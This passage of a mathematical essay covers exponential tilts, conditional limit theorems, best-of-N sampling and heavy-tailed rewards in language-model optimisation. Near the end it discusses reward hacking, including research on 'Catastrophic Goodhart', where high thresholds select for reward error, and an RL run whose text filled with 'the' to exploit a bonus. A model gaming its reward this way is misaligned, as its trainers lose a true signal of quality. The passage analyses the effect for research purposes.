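Convergence can be very slow. If the variances of normal variables are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite and the principle holds. But the sum grows only like log n, so the effective number of parts for the first variable is 7.5 after 1,000 parts and 14.4 after a million.

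Rabenoro's 2017 theorem excludes this slow case by requiring the variances of all the tilted parts to lie between two fixed positive bounds, so each part's share of the total variance is at most of order 1/n. Under further conditions on smoothness and moments, the approximation for a block of k unequal parts, given the exact sum, has an error of order k/n, as in Diaconis and Freedman's theorem. The approximation tilts each part's own original distribution by the same λ.

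### One token with half the variance

For example, the reward of a 1,000-token output could be a sum of independent normal contributions, one from each token. If 999 contributions have variance 1 and the contribution of one heavy token has variance 999, the heavy token accounts for half the variance of the reward. The filter keeps outputs whose reward is at least four standard deviations above the mean, about one in 32,000.

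The heavy token supplies half the variance of the sum, so its effective number of parts is 2. Conditioning on an exact sum would reduce the token's variance to 50% of the original. Conditioning on the threshold reduces it to 52%, because the sum of a kept output can still vary a little. The tilt would leave it unchanged. The token's mean is 2.99 of its own standard deviations, compared with 2.83 under the tilt, and its distribution is about 0.10 nats from the tilt. Adding light tokens would narrow this gap only if they reduced the heavy token's share of the variance. A million light tokens that together supplied the other half would leave the gap the same.

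Each light token carries 0.05% of the variance and has an effective number of parts of 1,998, and its distribution is about 0.00001 nats from the tilt. But as a block, the 999 light tokens carry half of the variance, the same as the heavy token, so the block's joint distribution is as far from its tilt as the heavy token's distribution is from its own.

A check of token frequencies at typical positions would therefore support the exponential formula, even though it fails at the one position that matters most for the reward. A single average can hide this too. One common measure of concentration, 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, is 4.0 for this output, which describes neither the heavy token nor the light ones. (How concentrated the rewards of real language models are is an empirical question.)

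When parts are not normal, their shares depend on their variances under the tilt, which can be very different from their variances under P. Suppose 99 parts are standard normal, and one more part has value 10 with probability 0.001 and value 0 otherwise. Under P, this part has a variance of 0.1 and a share of about 0.1%, so its effective number of parts appears to be nearly 1,000. A tilt with λ = 0.5 multiplies the odds of the value 10 by exp(5), or about 148, which raises its probability to 13% and the part's variance to 11.3. The normal parts still have variance 1, so this part's share rises to 10%, and the effective number of parts for the rare event is about 10. Variances measured on ordinary samples from the reference policy would not show this, because the value 10 appears in only one sample in a thousand.

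## Parts that depend on their neighbours

The probability of each token in a language model's output depends on the tokens before it, so tokens are not independent parts. The simplest model with this kind of dependence is a Markov chain, in which the distribution of the next part depends only on the current one. The conditional limit theorem still holds for a Markov chain if the reward is a sum over adjacent pairs. The limit is again an exponential tilt, but the tilt now applies to the chain's transition probabilities, and each tilted probability also depends on the rewards possible at later steps.

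### How to tilt a chain

Let P(b|a) be the probability that state b follows state a, and let r(a, b) be the reward for that step. The reward of a whole sequence is the sum over its n steps. Tilting the sequence multiplies its probability by the exponential of λ times this sum, which amounts to multiplying every transition probability by the exponential of its own reward:

G(a, b) = P(b|a) exp(λ r(a, b)).

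The rows of G do not sum to one, so G is not itself a Markov chain. Dividing each row by its sum would produce a chain, but not the tilted one, because the weight of a step also depends on what can follow it. Let Hⱼ(a) be the total weight of all the ways to continue from a for j more steps. Then H₀(a) = 1, and Hⱼ(a) is the sum over b of G(a, b) Hⱼ₋₁(b). With j steps left, the tilted probability of going from a to b is

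G(a, b) Hⱼ₋₁(b) / Hⱼ(a).

When many steps are left, Hⱼ(a) grows in proportion to ρʲ h(a). Here ρ is the largest eigenvalue of G and h is its eigenvector, so the sum over b of G(a, b) h(b) equals ρ h(a). Far from the end, the tilted sequence is therefore a Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities:

Q(b|a) = G(a, b) h(b) / (ρ h(a)).

If the parts are independent and each step's reward depends only on the new part, then h is constant, ρ equals the normalising constant Z, and the formula reduces to the ordinary tilt.

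Suppose, for example, a chain has two states, A and B, and stays where it is with probability 0.75 and switches with probability 0.25. A step from B to B scores 1 point, and every other step scores 0. The chain spends half its time in B, so it averages 0.375 points per step. If λ = log 1.5, the largest eigenvalue of G is 1.25, and its eigenvector has h(A) = 1 and h(B) = 2.

| Step | Reward | Reference chain | G | Tilted chain | Rows of G rescaled |
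|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| B to B | 1 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The tilted chain spends 80% of its time in B and averages 0.72 points per step. Moving from A to B earns no points, but the tilt raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.40 because the chain can earn points once it is in B. With many steps left, the continuations from B have twice the total weight of those from A, and this factor of two is the ratio h(B)/h(A).

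The chain in the last column accounts only for the reward of the next step, so it leaves A no sooner than the reference chain does and averages only 0.47 points. A larger λ can raise its average to 0.72 as well, but its relative entropy is then 0.084 nats per step, compared with 0.069 for the tilted chain.

### The theorem for Markov chains

Csiszár, Cover and Choi (1987), in *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning*, proved that conditioning on a high average reward leads to this same chain Q, with λ chosen so that Q averages t. Their theorem covers chains with finitely many states that can reach every state from every other. It also requires that some stationary chain using only the transitions allowed under P averages more than t. Given the first state, the joint distribution of the next few states then tends to that of Q as the sequence grows. If the chain also has no fixed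 period, the distribution of any short block far from both ends tends to that of a stationary stretch of Q.

The reason is the same as for independent parts. For a stationary chain R, let m(R) be its average reward per step, and let D(R||P) be the average of log(R(b|a)/P(b|a)) over its steps. The formula for Q gives

log(Q(b|a)/P(b|a)) = λ r(a, b) + log h(b) − log h(a) − log ρ.

A stationary chain enters each state as often as it leaves it, so the two terms in h cancel when we average over the steps of R. What remains is

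D(R||P) = D(R||Q) + λ m(R) − log ρ.

This is the identity from the first section with ρ in place of Z. As before, it follows that Q has the smallest relative entropy to P among all stationary chains that average at least t. The rate function is λt − log ρ, which *A basic introduction to large deviations* (2011) derives from the growth of G's powers. In the example, the rate function equals 0.069 nats, so the probability that n steps average 0.72 or more falls roughly like exp(−0.069n).

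The rest of the proof is the counting argument for Sanov's theorem, applied to adjacent pairs instead of single parts. Nearly all the sequences that reach the threshold have pair frequencies close to those of Q.

A biased coin shows why blocks in the middle need a chain without a fixed period. Suppose heads has probability 1/3, and a filter keeps only sequences in which heads and tails alternate. If the number of flips is odd, the first flip of a kept sequence is heads with probability 1/3, the second with probability 2/3, and the probabilities keep alternating. If the number is even, every flip is heads with probability 1/2. So the distribution of a flip in the middle does not converge as the sequence gets longer.

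The theorem also covers filters that forbid certain pairs, if we replace the forbidden entries of G with zero. For example, suppose a filter keeps only the sequences of fair coin flips without two tails in a row. The largest eigenvalue is then 0.809, and in long sequences that pass the filter, a tail follows a head 38% of the time. A program that generated flips one at a time and blocked the forbidden ones would put a tail after a head 50% of the time. The filter makes tails rarer because each tail forces the next flip to be a head, which leaves fewer ways to continue the sequence.

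If a part depends on the previous k parts instead of one, we can use overlapping blocks of k parts as the states. The reward may then depend on k + 1 consecutive parts. Most transitions between blocks are impossible because consecutive blocks must agree where they overlap, but the theorem of Csiszár and colleagues allows transitions with zero probability. Schroeder proved related results for compact metric state spaces, which can be infinite, in *I-Projection and Conditional Limit Theorems for Discrete Parameter Markov Processes* (1993).

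### Why the ends differ

The limit for blocks in the middle does not extend to the first part, even if the parts are independent before conditioning. Csiszár and colleagues show this with a fair coin and a filter that keeps only sequences in which at least a set share of adjacent pairs are two heads. Suppose that share is 82.5%, compared with the 25% expected without the filter. In long sequences that pass, a flip in the middle has a 90% probability of being heads, but the first flip has only a 75% probability and the second 87.5%. The first flip is less likely to be heads than one in the middle because it belongs to only one adjacent pair instead of two.

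Csiszár and colleagues proved that the first flip does not have the same distribution as the middle flips, but they left the limit of its distribution as an open problem. For a single threshold, the eigenvector gives this limit. The limiting probability that the sequence starts in state a is proportional to a's original probability times h(a), because the first state affects the weight of the continuations but hardly changes where a long sum falls relative to the threshold. In the coin example, h is three times as large for heads as for tails, which gives the 75%.

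If the last flip also formed a pair with the first, closing the sequence into a loop, all flips would have the same distribution by symmetry. Csiszár and colleagues found it surprising that such a small change in the condition could matter.

Near the end of a tilted sequence, the transition probabilities change because less future reward remains. In the two-state example, the probability of going from A to B is 0.40 far from the end. With four steps left it is 0.376, then 0.354, then 0.314, and on the last step it is 0.25, its value in the reference chain. Each additional step remaining roughly halves the distance to the limit of 0.40, since the second eigenvalue of G is half the first. If the chain's dependence on its earlier state faded more slowly, the end effects would extend over more steps.

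### Best-of-N on long outputs

Yang and colleagues used the large deviation theory of independent tokens to compare best-of-N with the tilt. They assume that an output consists of n independent tokens from one distribution over a finite vocabulary, and that the reward is a sum over tokens. The number of samples grows exponentially with length, as N = exp(nδ). The comparison is with the tilt whose relative entropy to the reference policy is nδ nats. Their theorem is

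D(best-of-N||tilt)/n → 0 as n → ∞.

N samples are just enough to find an event of probability about 1/N, or exp(−nδ). By Cramér's theorem, the best sample therefore has an average reward close to s, the value at which the rate function equals δ. The tilt's average reward is also s. Best-of-N has a relative entropy of at most log N = nδ to the reference policy, so it stays within the tilt's budget. By the bound used earlier for batches, the relative entropy of best-of-N to the tilt is then at most λ times its shortfall in total reward, which becomes negligible relative to n.

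Unlike the tilt, best-of-N does not keep the tokens independent. Yang and colleagues give an example with two tokens and N = 2. Each token is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and rewards log 6, 0 and log 2. Best-of-2 returns 0 in a given position with probability 0.334. If the tokens were independent, both would be 0 with probability 0.112, but the actual probability is 0.078. It is lower because one high-scoring token is often enough for a sequence to win.

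Balasundaram and Rameshwar, in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove the same limit for Markov chains. Their chain can get from every state to every other, has no fixed period and starts from its stationary distribution. A state can be a block of the last few tokens, and the reward is a sum over adjacent states. The tilt is then the sequence with changing transition probabilities described above, which approaches the eigenvector chain away from the end. To prove the theorem, they show that the relative entropy per step between best-of-N and the tilt tends to

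δ − λs + log ρ,

where s is the average reward that both methods approach. This is zero because the tilted chain's own relative entropy per step is λs − log ρ, and λ was chosen to make that equal to δ. In the two-state example, δ = 0.069, so matching the tilt's average of 0.72 points takes about 970 samples for 100 steps and about 10³⁰ for 1,000 steps.

Both theorems concern only the gap per token. Yang and colleagues describe the relative entropy between the two distributions as vanishingly small, but their theorem shows this only after division by n. If the tokens' rewards were normal, 1,000 tokens with δ = 0.1 would give a gap of about 2.0 nats for the whole output, or 0.002 per token. Under the same assumption, the whole-output gap grows like half the logarithm of n, as it does for a threshold.

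Yang and colleagues also conjecture that unusual outputs have the same large deviation rates under best-of-N as under the tilt. A bound in Balasundaram and Rameshwar's proof rules this out. Under best-of-N, the probability that the average reward falls short of s by a fixed amount is at most about exp(−exp(nγ)) for some γ > 0, because all exp(nδ) samples would have to fall short. This makes the large deviation rate of the shortfall infinite, whereas the rate under the tilt is finite because the probability decreases only exponentially in n.

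### How many samples this takes

N grows exponentially, which makes the theorems impractical for ordinary use. For outputs of 1,000 tokens, N is about 22,000 at δ = 0.01 and about 3 × 10⁴³ at δ = 0.1. For 10,000 tokens, N is about 3 × 10⁴³ even at δ = 0.01.

In practice N is usually fixed, so δ shrinks as outputs get longer. Best-of-1,000 has a relative entropy of at most 5.9 nats to the reference policy (the model before any optimisation), which is 0.006 nats per token for outputs of 1,000 tokens. By this measure best-of-N is also extremely close to the reference policy, so we can learn very little about best-of-N from the gap per token.

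With few samples, the budgets in the theorem do not match either. Yang and colleagues use an example with ten tokens from the three-token distribution above, N ≈ 3 and δ = 0.11, and call the average token frequencies of best-of-N "remarkably close" to the tilt. But best-of-3 has a relative entropy of at most log 3 − 2/3 = 0.43 nats to the reference policy, while the tilt's budget is 1.1 nats. The tilt gives the three tokens probabilities of about 0.39, 0.16 and 0.45. A normal approximation with a small correction puts the best-of-3 frequencies near 0.30, 0.21 and 0.49, roughly halfway between the reference policy and the tilt. The difference between the budgets is at most about one nat when N is large, so it becomes negligible per token as n grows.

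### Is a language model a Markov chain?

A model that computes each token from a limited window of text is formally a Markov chain whose states are the possible contents of the window. Each step appends a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest one. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that, for a finite vocabulary, this chain has a unique stationary distribution, which it approaches from any prompt.

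But if an output is shorter than the window, every step lengthens the text, so the chain never visits the same state twice and the frequencies of its states cannot settle. Any distribution over texts shorter than the window is a Markov chain in this sense, however strongly its tokens depend on one another. Calling it a Markov chain is therefore not enough to show that the limit theorem applies.

The theorem needs outputs much longer than the time the chain takes to forget its start. Zekri and colleagues bound the distance from the stationary distribution after n steps by

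(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. There are T^K full windows, so ε can be at most 1/T^K. For GPT-3, T^K is more than 10^9,600, and the bound says almost nothing until the model has produced a comparable number of windows of text. The real chain may forget its start much faster than this worst case, but the bound cannot establish that it does.

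Even a tiny chain can converge slowly. Zekri and colleagues trained a small GPT-like model on strings of 0s and 1s, with a three-digit window and only 14 possible contexts. They then varied the sampling temperature, with lower temperatures favouring likely tokens more strongly. The chain converged in about 30 steps at temperature 2 and 300 at temperature 1, but it had not converged after a million steps at temperature 0.2. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a different chain, which repeatedly resamples words in an existing passage. At temperature 0.1, a passage about rabies kept much of its meaning for thousands of steps.

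Models with a short memory fit the theorem better. An n-gram model predicts each token from the previous few, and *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) treats it as a Markov chain on those contexts. If the chain can reach every context from every other and has no fixed period, the context frequencies in a single text converge to a unique stationary distribution as the text grows. A real language model might behave approximately like such a chain if distant tokens had little effect on the next one.

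Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured part of this effect by giving a model two different prompts followed by the same human-written text and tracking the difference between the model's internal states in the two cases. In trained models, beyond the first layers, this difference shrank roughly like t^(−α) after t tokens, with α between 0.55 and 0.7. At that rate it falls by a factor of only 10 to 18 between the 16th token and the 1,024th, whereas the influence of the first state in the two-state chain halves at every step.

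These measurements hold the text fixed, so they show how much the prompt still matters once the text after it is known. When the model writes its own text, Xiang expects the prompt's influence to come mainly through that text. For example, a French prompt can lead to a French answer, and each French sentence makes the next one likely to be French. The next token may then depend very little on the prompt directly, even though the prompt may continue to affect the output indefinitely.

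Suppose the two-state chain switches with probability 0.001 instead of 0.25, and each output has 500 steps. About 61% of outputs never switch at all. A filter that requires an average reward of at least 0.72 keeps about 41% of outputs, and nearly three-quarters of those start in B and stay there. The average reward of the kept outputs is about 0.96, far above the threshold. The theorem still holds for this chain, but only for outputs long enough to switch many times.

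Two other simplifying assumptions are that the chain starts in a stationary state and that it can get from every state to every other. A real output starts from a particular prompt, which makes little difference in the limit if the influence of past states fades quickly. It also ends when the model produces a stop token, and a chain that can stop for good cannot get from every state to every other. Balasundaram and Rameshwar avoid this second problem by using a fixed output length. They leave to future work an analysis under mixing conditions, which quantify how fast the influence of a process's past fades.

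### Long trajectories with a reward at each step

Physicists studying systems out of equilibrium use the same eigenvector construction and call the resulting chain the driven process. Chetrite and Touchette (2014), in *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations*, show that a process conditioned on its time average is asymptotically equivalent to the driven process. Here too, equivalence refers to log probabilities divided by time. It requires a convex rate function, as *Variational and optimal control representations of conditioned and driven processes* (2015) explains. Finite chains of the kind considered here always have one.

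In *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory* (2021), Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues apply the construction to an agent that receives a reward at every step. Each state of the chain is now a situation paired with an action. They shift the rewards so that none is positive, and let the trajectory survive each step with a probability equal to the exponential of λ times the reward. Conditioning on survival to the end gives the exponential tilt exactly for a trajectory of any length, for the same reason that rejection sampling with exponential acceptance does. Only the formula with a fixed eigenvector requires a long trajectory.

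In this setting, the logarithm of the eigenvector is, up to a constant, λ times the value function from RL, which is the expected future reward minus the KL penalty. In the two-state example, being in B instead of A is worth log 2/log 1.5, or about 1.7 points. The optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each action by the eigenvector's value for that action and rescales the results.

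Arriojas and colleagues checked the approximation on trajectories of 250 steps. They compared the exact distribution over situations and actions at each step with the stationary distribution of the driven process. The two agreed closely in the middle of the trajectory and differed near its ends, as one would expect from the theorem of Csiszár and colleagues.

A random environment adds a further difficulty. Conditioning on high reward changes the distribution of everything in the trajectory, including the environment's random outcomes, but a policy controls only its own actions. Arriojas and colleagues mostly solve the version of the problem in which the environment's probabilities can also change. That version can lead to opposite preferences from the one in which only the policy can change.

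Suppose a reference policy chooses at every step between a safe action, which earns 1 point, and a gamble, which earns 3 points with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. It picks each half the time and averages 0.875 points per step. If we keep only long trajectories that average at least 1.68 points, which corresponds to λ = log 2, the policy gambles 58% of the time in them, and 73% of the gambles succeed. No policy has an expected average above 1 point, so the high scores in the kept trajectories are due to luck.

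A network trained to imitate the actions in those trajectories would also gamble 58% of the time, but its gambles would succeed only at the usual rate. It would average 0.855 points, less than the reference policy. A network trained by RL with a KL penalty on the policy alone, at the same λ, would gamble 46% of the time and average 0.886 points.

This difference disappears when the environment is deterministic. Text generation is deterministic in this sense, because each new context is the old one plus the chosen token. An agent that runs code or searches the web can receive unpredictable results, and a filter on its total reward would then select for lucky results as well as for good actions.

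## When many parts still fail: a shared cause or a heavy tail

Suppose a model starts each output by choosing between two plans, and the output has 100 parts that each succeed or fail. With probability 0.9 the model follows plan A, and each part then succeeds with probability 0.5. With probability 0.1 it follows plan B, and each part then succeeds with probability 0.8. Given the plan, the parts are independent, and no part matters more than another. The conditional limit theorem would still give the wrong answer, even with a million parts, because every part depends on the same choice of plan.

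### One choice that affects every part

If a filter keeps only outputs with at least 70 successes, a plan B output passes with probability 0.994 and a plan A output with probability 0.00004. Plan A is nine times as common as plan B before filtering, but it accounts for only one in 2,800 of the kept outputs. The parts of a kept output succeed 80.1% of the time, because nearly all kept outputs come from plan B and the threshold excludes few plan B outputs.

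If we ignored the shared plan and applied the theorem anyway, we would predict a tilt by the number of successes, with an average of 70.

| | λ | Share of plan B | Success rate | Outputs with fewer than 70 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 10% | 53% | 90% |
| Kept by the filter | none | 99.96% | 80.1% | 0 |
| Tilt averaging 70 successes | 0.089 | 61% | 70% | 39% |
| Tilt averaging 80.1 successes | 0.158 | 92% | 80.1% | 8% |

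The tilt that averages 70 successes mixes plan B outputs, which have about 81, with plan A outputs, which have about 52. Fewer than one in twenty of these outputs have between 65 and 75. As the number of parts grows, plan B's share approaches two thirds under this tilt but approaches one among the kept outputs.

The theorem applies within each plan. Under plan A, the filter tilts each part with λ = 0.85, so that it succeeds about 70% of the time. Under plan B, the threshold is below the mean, so λ is 0. The filter also weights each plan by its chance of passing. A tilt of the whole output must use the same λ for both plans.

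The relative entropy per part tends to zero, even though a part succeeds 80% of the time in kept outputs and 70% of the time under the tilt that averages 70. The total relative entropy of the kept outputs from that tilt is 0.56 nats, and it approaches log 1.5, or 0.41 nats, as parts are added. Earlier sections used this total to bound the error in each part, but that bound requires the parts to be independent under the tilt, and here they share a plan.

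A stronger tilt, one that averages 80.1 successes, is closer to the kept outputs. Its gap from them is 0.27 nats, which vanishes as n grows. So a suitable tilt exists in this example, but setting the tilt's mean equal to the threshold does not produce it. That rule works again for thresholds above 80%. At 85%, the tilt with that mean gives plan A a share of only one in 2,000.

The share of plan B is also very sensitive to λ. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.15 increases the share from 33% to 90%. With 10,000 parts, nearly the same change happens as λ rises from 0.0005 to 0.0015. If a developer trained on the number of successes with a KL penalty, a small change in the penalty could switch most outputs from one plan to the other.

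### Averages that no tilt makes typical

The rate function explains this jump. Under plan A, the probability that the success rate is near x falls like exp(−n I_A(x)), and under plan B like exp(−n I_B(x)). For large n the larger of the two dominates, and the fixed factors 0.9 and 0.1 do not affect the exponent, so the mixture's rate function I(x) is the smaller of I_A(x) and I_B(x). It is zero at 0.5 and 0.8, and rises to 0.053 nats between them.

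A tilt multiplies these probabilities by exp(nλx), so its outputs concentrate where λx − I(x) is greatest. On a graph of I, this is where a line of slope λ, raised from below, first touches the curve. The line can touch the curve only where I equals its convex hull, the highest convex function that nowhere exceeds I, so it never touches the hump between 0.5 and 0.8. The typical success rate under a tilt therefore jumps from 0.5 to 0.8 as λ passes zero. The expected success rate can take any value in between, but only by mixing the two plans.

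Touchette (2014), in *Equivalence and nonequivalence of ensembles*, proves a general version for physical systems, where energy replaces the success rate and the entropy is minus the rate function. The microcanonical ensemble, which fixes the energy, is equivalent to a canonical ensemble, which tilts the distribution exponentially by energy, wherever the entropy is strictly concave. If the entropy at some energy lies below its concave hull, no canonical ensemble has that energy as its typical value. The typical energy jumps past such values as the tilt varies, which physicists call a first-order phase transition.

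Touchette also measures the mismatch by the relative entropy per part between the ensemble with a fixed average and a tilt. As the number of parts grows, this approaches the height of the rate function above the touching line of slope λ. If a filter accepts only outputs with exactly 70 successes in 100 parts, and the same percentage in longer outputs, the relative entropy for even the best tilt approaches 0.028 nats per part. Examining single parts would not reveal the mismatch, since each succeeds 70% of the time under both the filter and the tilt that averages 70%.

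A threshold can also leave a gap per part if a plan becomes rarer as outputs get longer. Suppose plan B has probability exp(−0.05n), which is 0.7% for 100 parts. This adds 0.05 to its rate function. At a success rate of 65%, plan A's rate function is 0.046 nats per part, which is less than the 0.05 for choosing plan B. Long outputs that pass a 65% threshold therefore follow plan A, and about 65% of their parts succeed. At a 66% threshold, plan A's rate function would be 0.052, so the kept outputs would follow plan B and 80% of their parts would succeed.

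No tilt produces outputs like those kept at a 65% success rate. When λ is below 0.171, typical outputs follow plan A and succeed less than 54.3% of the time, and when it is above 0.171, they follow plan B and succeed more than 82.6% of the time. Every tilt differs from the kept outputs by at least 0.024 nats per part, regardless of output length.

According to Touchette, systems with short-range interactions have concave entropies, while long-range interactions, such as gravity, can make the entropy nonconcave. A plan has a similar long-range effect, because the first part is evidence about the last however far apart they are. In the Markov chains of the previous section, this evidence fades with distance, and the rate functions are convex.

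### One huge part

Independent parts with a common distribution can also fail to follow a tilt when that distribution is heavy-tailed. This means that its upper tail falls more slowly than every exponential, so exp(λx) P(X > x) grows without limit for every λ > 0. The normalising constant Z is then infinite for every λ > 0, and no such tilt exists.

If 100 parts each have P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, each has mean 1.5 and the expected total is 150. A filter that requires an average of at least 2.5 needs a total of 250. The total has a standard deviation of only 8.7, so moderate increases across many parts are extremely unlikely to add the missing 100. It is much more likely that a single part exceeds about 100. Each part has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, so about one output in 10,000 passes.

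Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009), in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations*, prove the general result for subexponential distributions, such as power laws and lognormals. For these, the probability that a sum exceeds a high value is close to n times the probability that a single part exceeds it. Given that the sum exceeds a high enough threshold, the largest part follows a truncation of its original distribution, and the other n − 1 parts jointly behave almost like independent draws from P. For light tails, by contrast, the tilt describes only blocks that are short relative to the output.

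In the example, 99 parts keep their mean of about 1.5, and the largest is above roughly 101.5. Its median is about 128 and its mean about 152. The average of a kept output is therefore 3.0, well above the required 2.5. With light tails, the average would barely exceed the threshold.

The inequality (∗) from the proof of the theorem still holds, but here it implies that the distribution of a randomly chosen part tends to P itself. It bounds the relative entropy of one part's distribution with respect to P by −log P(Aₙ)/n, which is 0.092 nats here, and this bound tends to zero because P(Aₙ) falls only like a power of n. The huge part does not affect the limit because a randomly chosen part is the huge one with probability only 1/n.

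Physicists call this condensation, as Cator and Ferrari note. It also explains Chatterjee's example with two constraints, which Nam describes. The square of an exponential variable has the tail exp(−√x), which is too heavy for a tilt. One part still accounts for a large sum even when the tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite. *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand* (2021) shows that exactly one part then exceeds the threshold with probability close to 1, while the others add up to little by comparison.

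A language model with a limited output length has finitely many outputs, so its rewards are bounded and every tilt exists, but the tilt can still be inaccurate. If we cap the parts in the example at 1,000, the tilt with mean 2.5 has λ = 0.015. It leaves nearly all of the distribution unchanged and gives each part about a 0.1% chance of a value near the cap. Roughly 90% of tilted outputs contain no such value and miss the threshold, while the others far exceed it. The theorem gives a good approximation only when an output has many thousands of parts and typically contains several values near the cap.

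### Light tails and thresholds that grow

An example with two parts shows why the tail determines how an excess is divided. Suppose each part has density exp(−g(x)) and they sum to t. The probability of the split x and t − x is proportional to exp(−g(x) − g(t − x)). For a normal distribution, g is convex, and an equal split is the most likely. For an exponential distribution, g is linear, and every split is equally likely. For a power law, g is concave at large values, so one part makes up almost all of t.

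In *Light tails*, Broniatowski and Cao (2013) study many parts whose density falls faster than any exponential, when the required average aₙ grows with n. They describe an earlier result that, under suitable conditions, every part then differs from aₙ by an amount that is small relative to aₙ. For example, with 100 normal parts and a required average of 10, all the parts lie between 6 and 14 more than 99% of the time. They also prove that, if aₙ does not grow too fast, each part still follows the tilt with mean aₙ, with an error that tends to zero in total variation.

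*A Gibbs Conditional theorem under extreme deviation* (Biret, Broniatowski and Cao, 2016) shows that a few parts remain approximately independent, each following the tilt, if aₙ grows more slowly than s√n, where s is the standard deviation of a part under the tilt. If aₙ grows at the rate s√n, the approximate density at a fixed value gains an extra normal factor and no longer factorises over the parts. For normal parts conditioned on an exact average, however, this factor matters only at values far below aₙ, which almost never occur. In this normal case, the total variation distance between a part's conditional distribution and the tilt is the same for every aₙ and tends to zero as n grows.

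### Quality plus error

A learned reward can be written as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of an output and X is the error in the reward. This sum has only two parts, and generating more tokens does not add a third. A developer can raise only the threshold t.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask what happens to V as t rises, assuming that V and X are independent. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. As with unequal parts, the filter weights each quality v by the chance that the error supplies the rest. Scaled to equal 1 at v = 0, this weight is

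w(v) = P(X ≥ t − v) / P(X ≥ t).

For a power-law error, w(v) tends to 1 as t grows, because moving a distant threshold by v barely changes the probability of exceeding it. For an exponential error with mean 1, w(v) equals exp(v) for every v up to t, so the filter tilts the quality distribution with λ = 1. For a normal error, w(v) grows ever more steeply with v. The table shows the expected quality of the kept outputs when V is standard normal.

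| Distribution of the error | t = 4 | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 2.21 | 5.10 | 50.0 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Power law, P(X > x) = 1/x³ | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

With the power law, a moderate threshold improves quality, but a very high one selects almost entirely for error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, as the threshold t grows, the expected quality V returns to its original mean if the error X is subexponential and the tail of V is lighter by more than a factor of t. For ordinary values of V, the weight is close to 1. A moderately large V would still require a large X, and one huge term is more likely than two large ones. Values of V near t are too rare to matter because V has the lighter tail.

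They also prove that the expected quality grows without limit if V has no upper bound and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to zero. For any level c, an output with quality above c + 1 needs at least one unit less error to pass than one with quality below c. At high thresholds, this difference makes the higher-quality output overwhelmingly more likely to pass, so the share of kept outputs with quality below c tends to zero.

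The result for heavy tails holds only if quality has a lighter tail than error. If both have the same power-law tail, each is the huge term in half of the kept outputs. This follows from the theorem of Armendáriz and Loulakis, which also holds for fixed n as the threshold rises.

### A KL penalty with heavy-tailed rewards

A KL penalty does not prevent this failure. Kwa and colleagues show that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small relative entropy to the reference policy. These policies make very high rewards slightly more probable.

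With the tail 1/x³, for instance, a reward above one million has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Raising this probability to 10⁻⁵ increases the expected reward by 15 and D(R||P) by about 0.0003 nats. Higher cut-offs give the same gain with even less divergence, so the objective m(R) − β D(R||P) has no maximum for any β. The expected quality hardly changes, since the policy behaves like the reference policy 99.999% of the time.

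If quality and error are independent and both have tails lighter than every exponential, the penalty works as intended, and lowering β increases the expected quality towards its upper limit. The tilt acts on V and X separately with the same λ, as it does on two prompts in one batch.

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N with artificial errors and up to 65,536 samples. Quality rose steadily when the error was normal. With heavy-tailed lognormal and Student t errors, it rose and then fell, with the decline usually starting between 100 and 1,000 samples. They also trained a language model by RL with a KL target, using a reward with an extreme bonus for the word "the". The reward passed one billion while the text filled with "the", which clipping the reward would have prevented.

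*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports the same rise and collapse under a KL penalty when the reward was made heavy-tailed. Penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL divergence as a special case, kept reward and quality more closely aligned.

### Measured tails

Whether this matters in practice depends on the tails of real reward distributions. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each of two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The rewards were approximately normal for the Pythia model and for the Llama texts, but ambiguous for Starling on random tokens.

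Sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences with high rewards. The best had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and a log probability of −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in expected reward. A heavy tail would instead allow large gains with little divergence, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

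For Starling on random tokens, the Hill estimator was about 0.2 at high rewards. The estimator averages the log ratio of the largest values to a cut-off, and for a power law 1/xᵃ it estimates 1/a. But it is positive for every distribution, and its expected value for the top 1% of a standard normal is 0.13, so 0.2 is weak evidence for a power law.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for excesses over a high threshold, or check whether its parameters stayed stable as the threshold changed. The distribution's shape parameter ξ is positive for power laws, zero for exponential-like tails and negative for bounded ones. Its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√k for k excesses, or about 0.06 when ξ is near zero and the excesses are the top 1% of 30,000 rewards (k = 300). Even an exact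 value of zero would not show whether the tail is subexponential, because normal and lognormal tails both have ξ = 0 but only the lognormal is subexponential.

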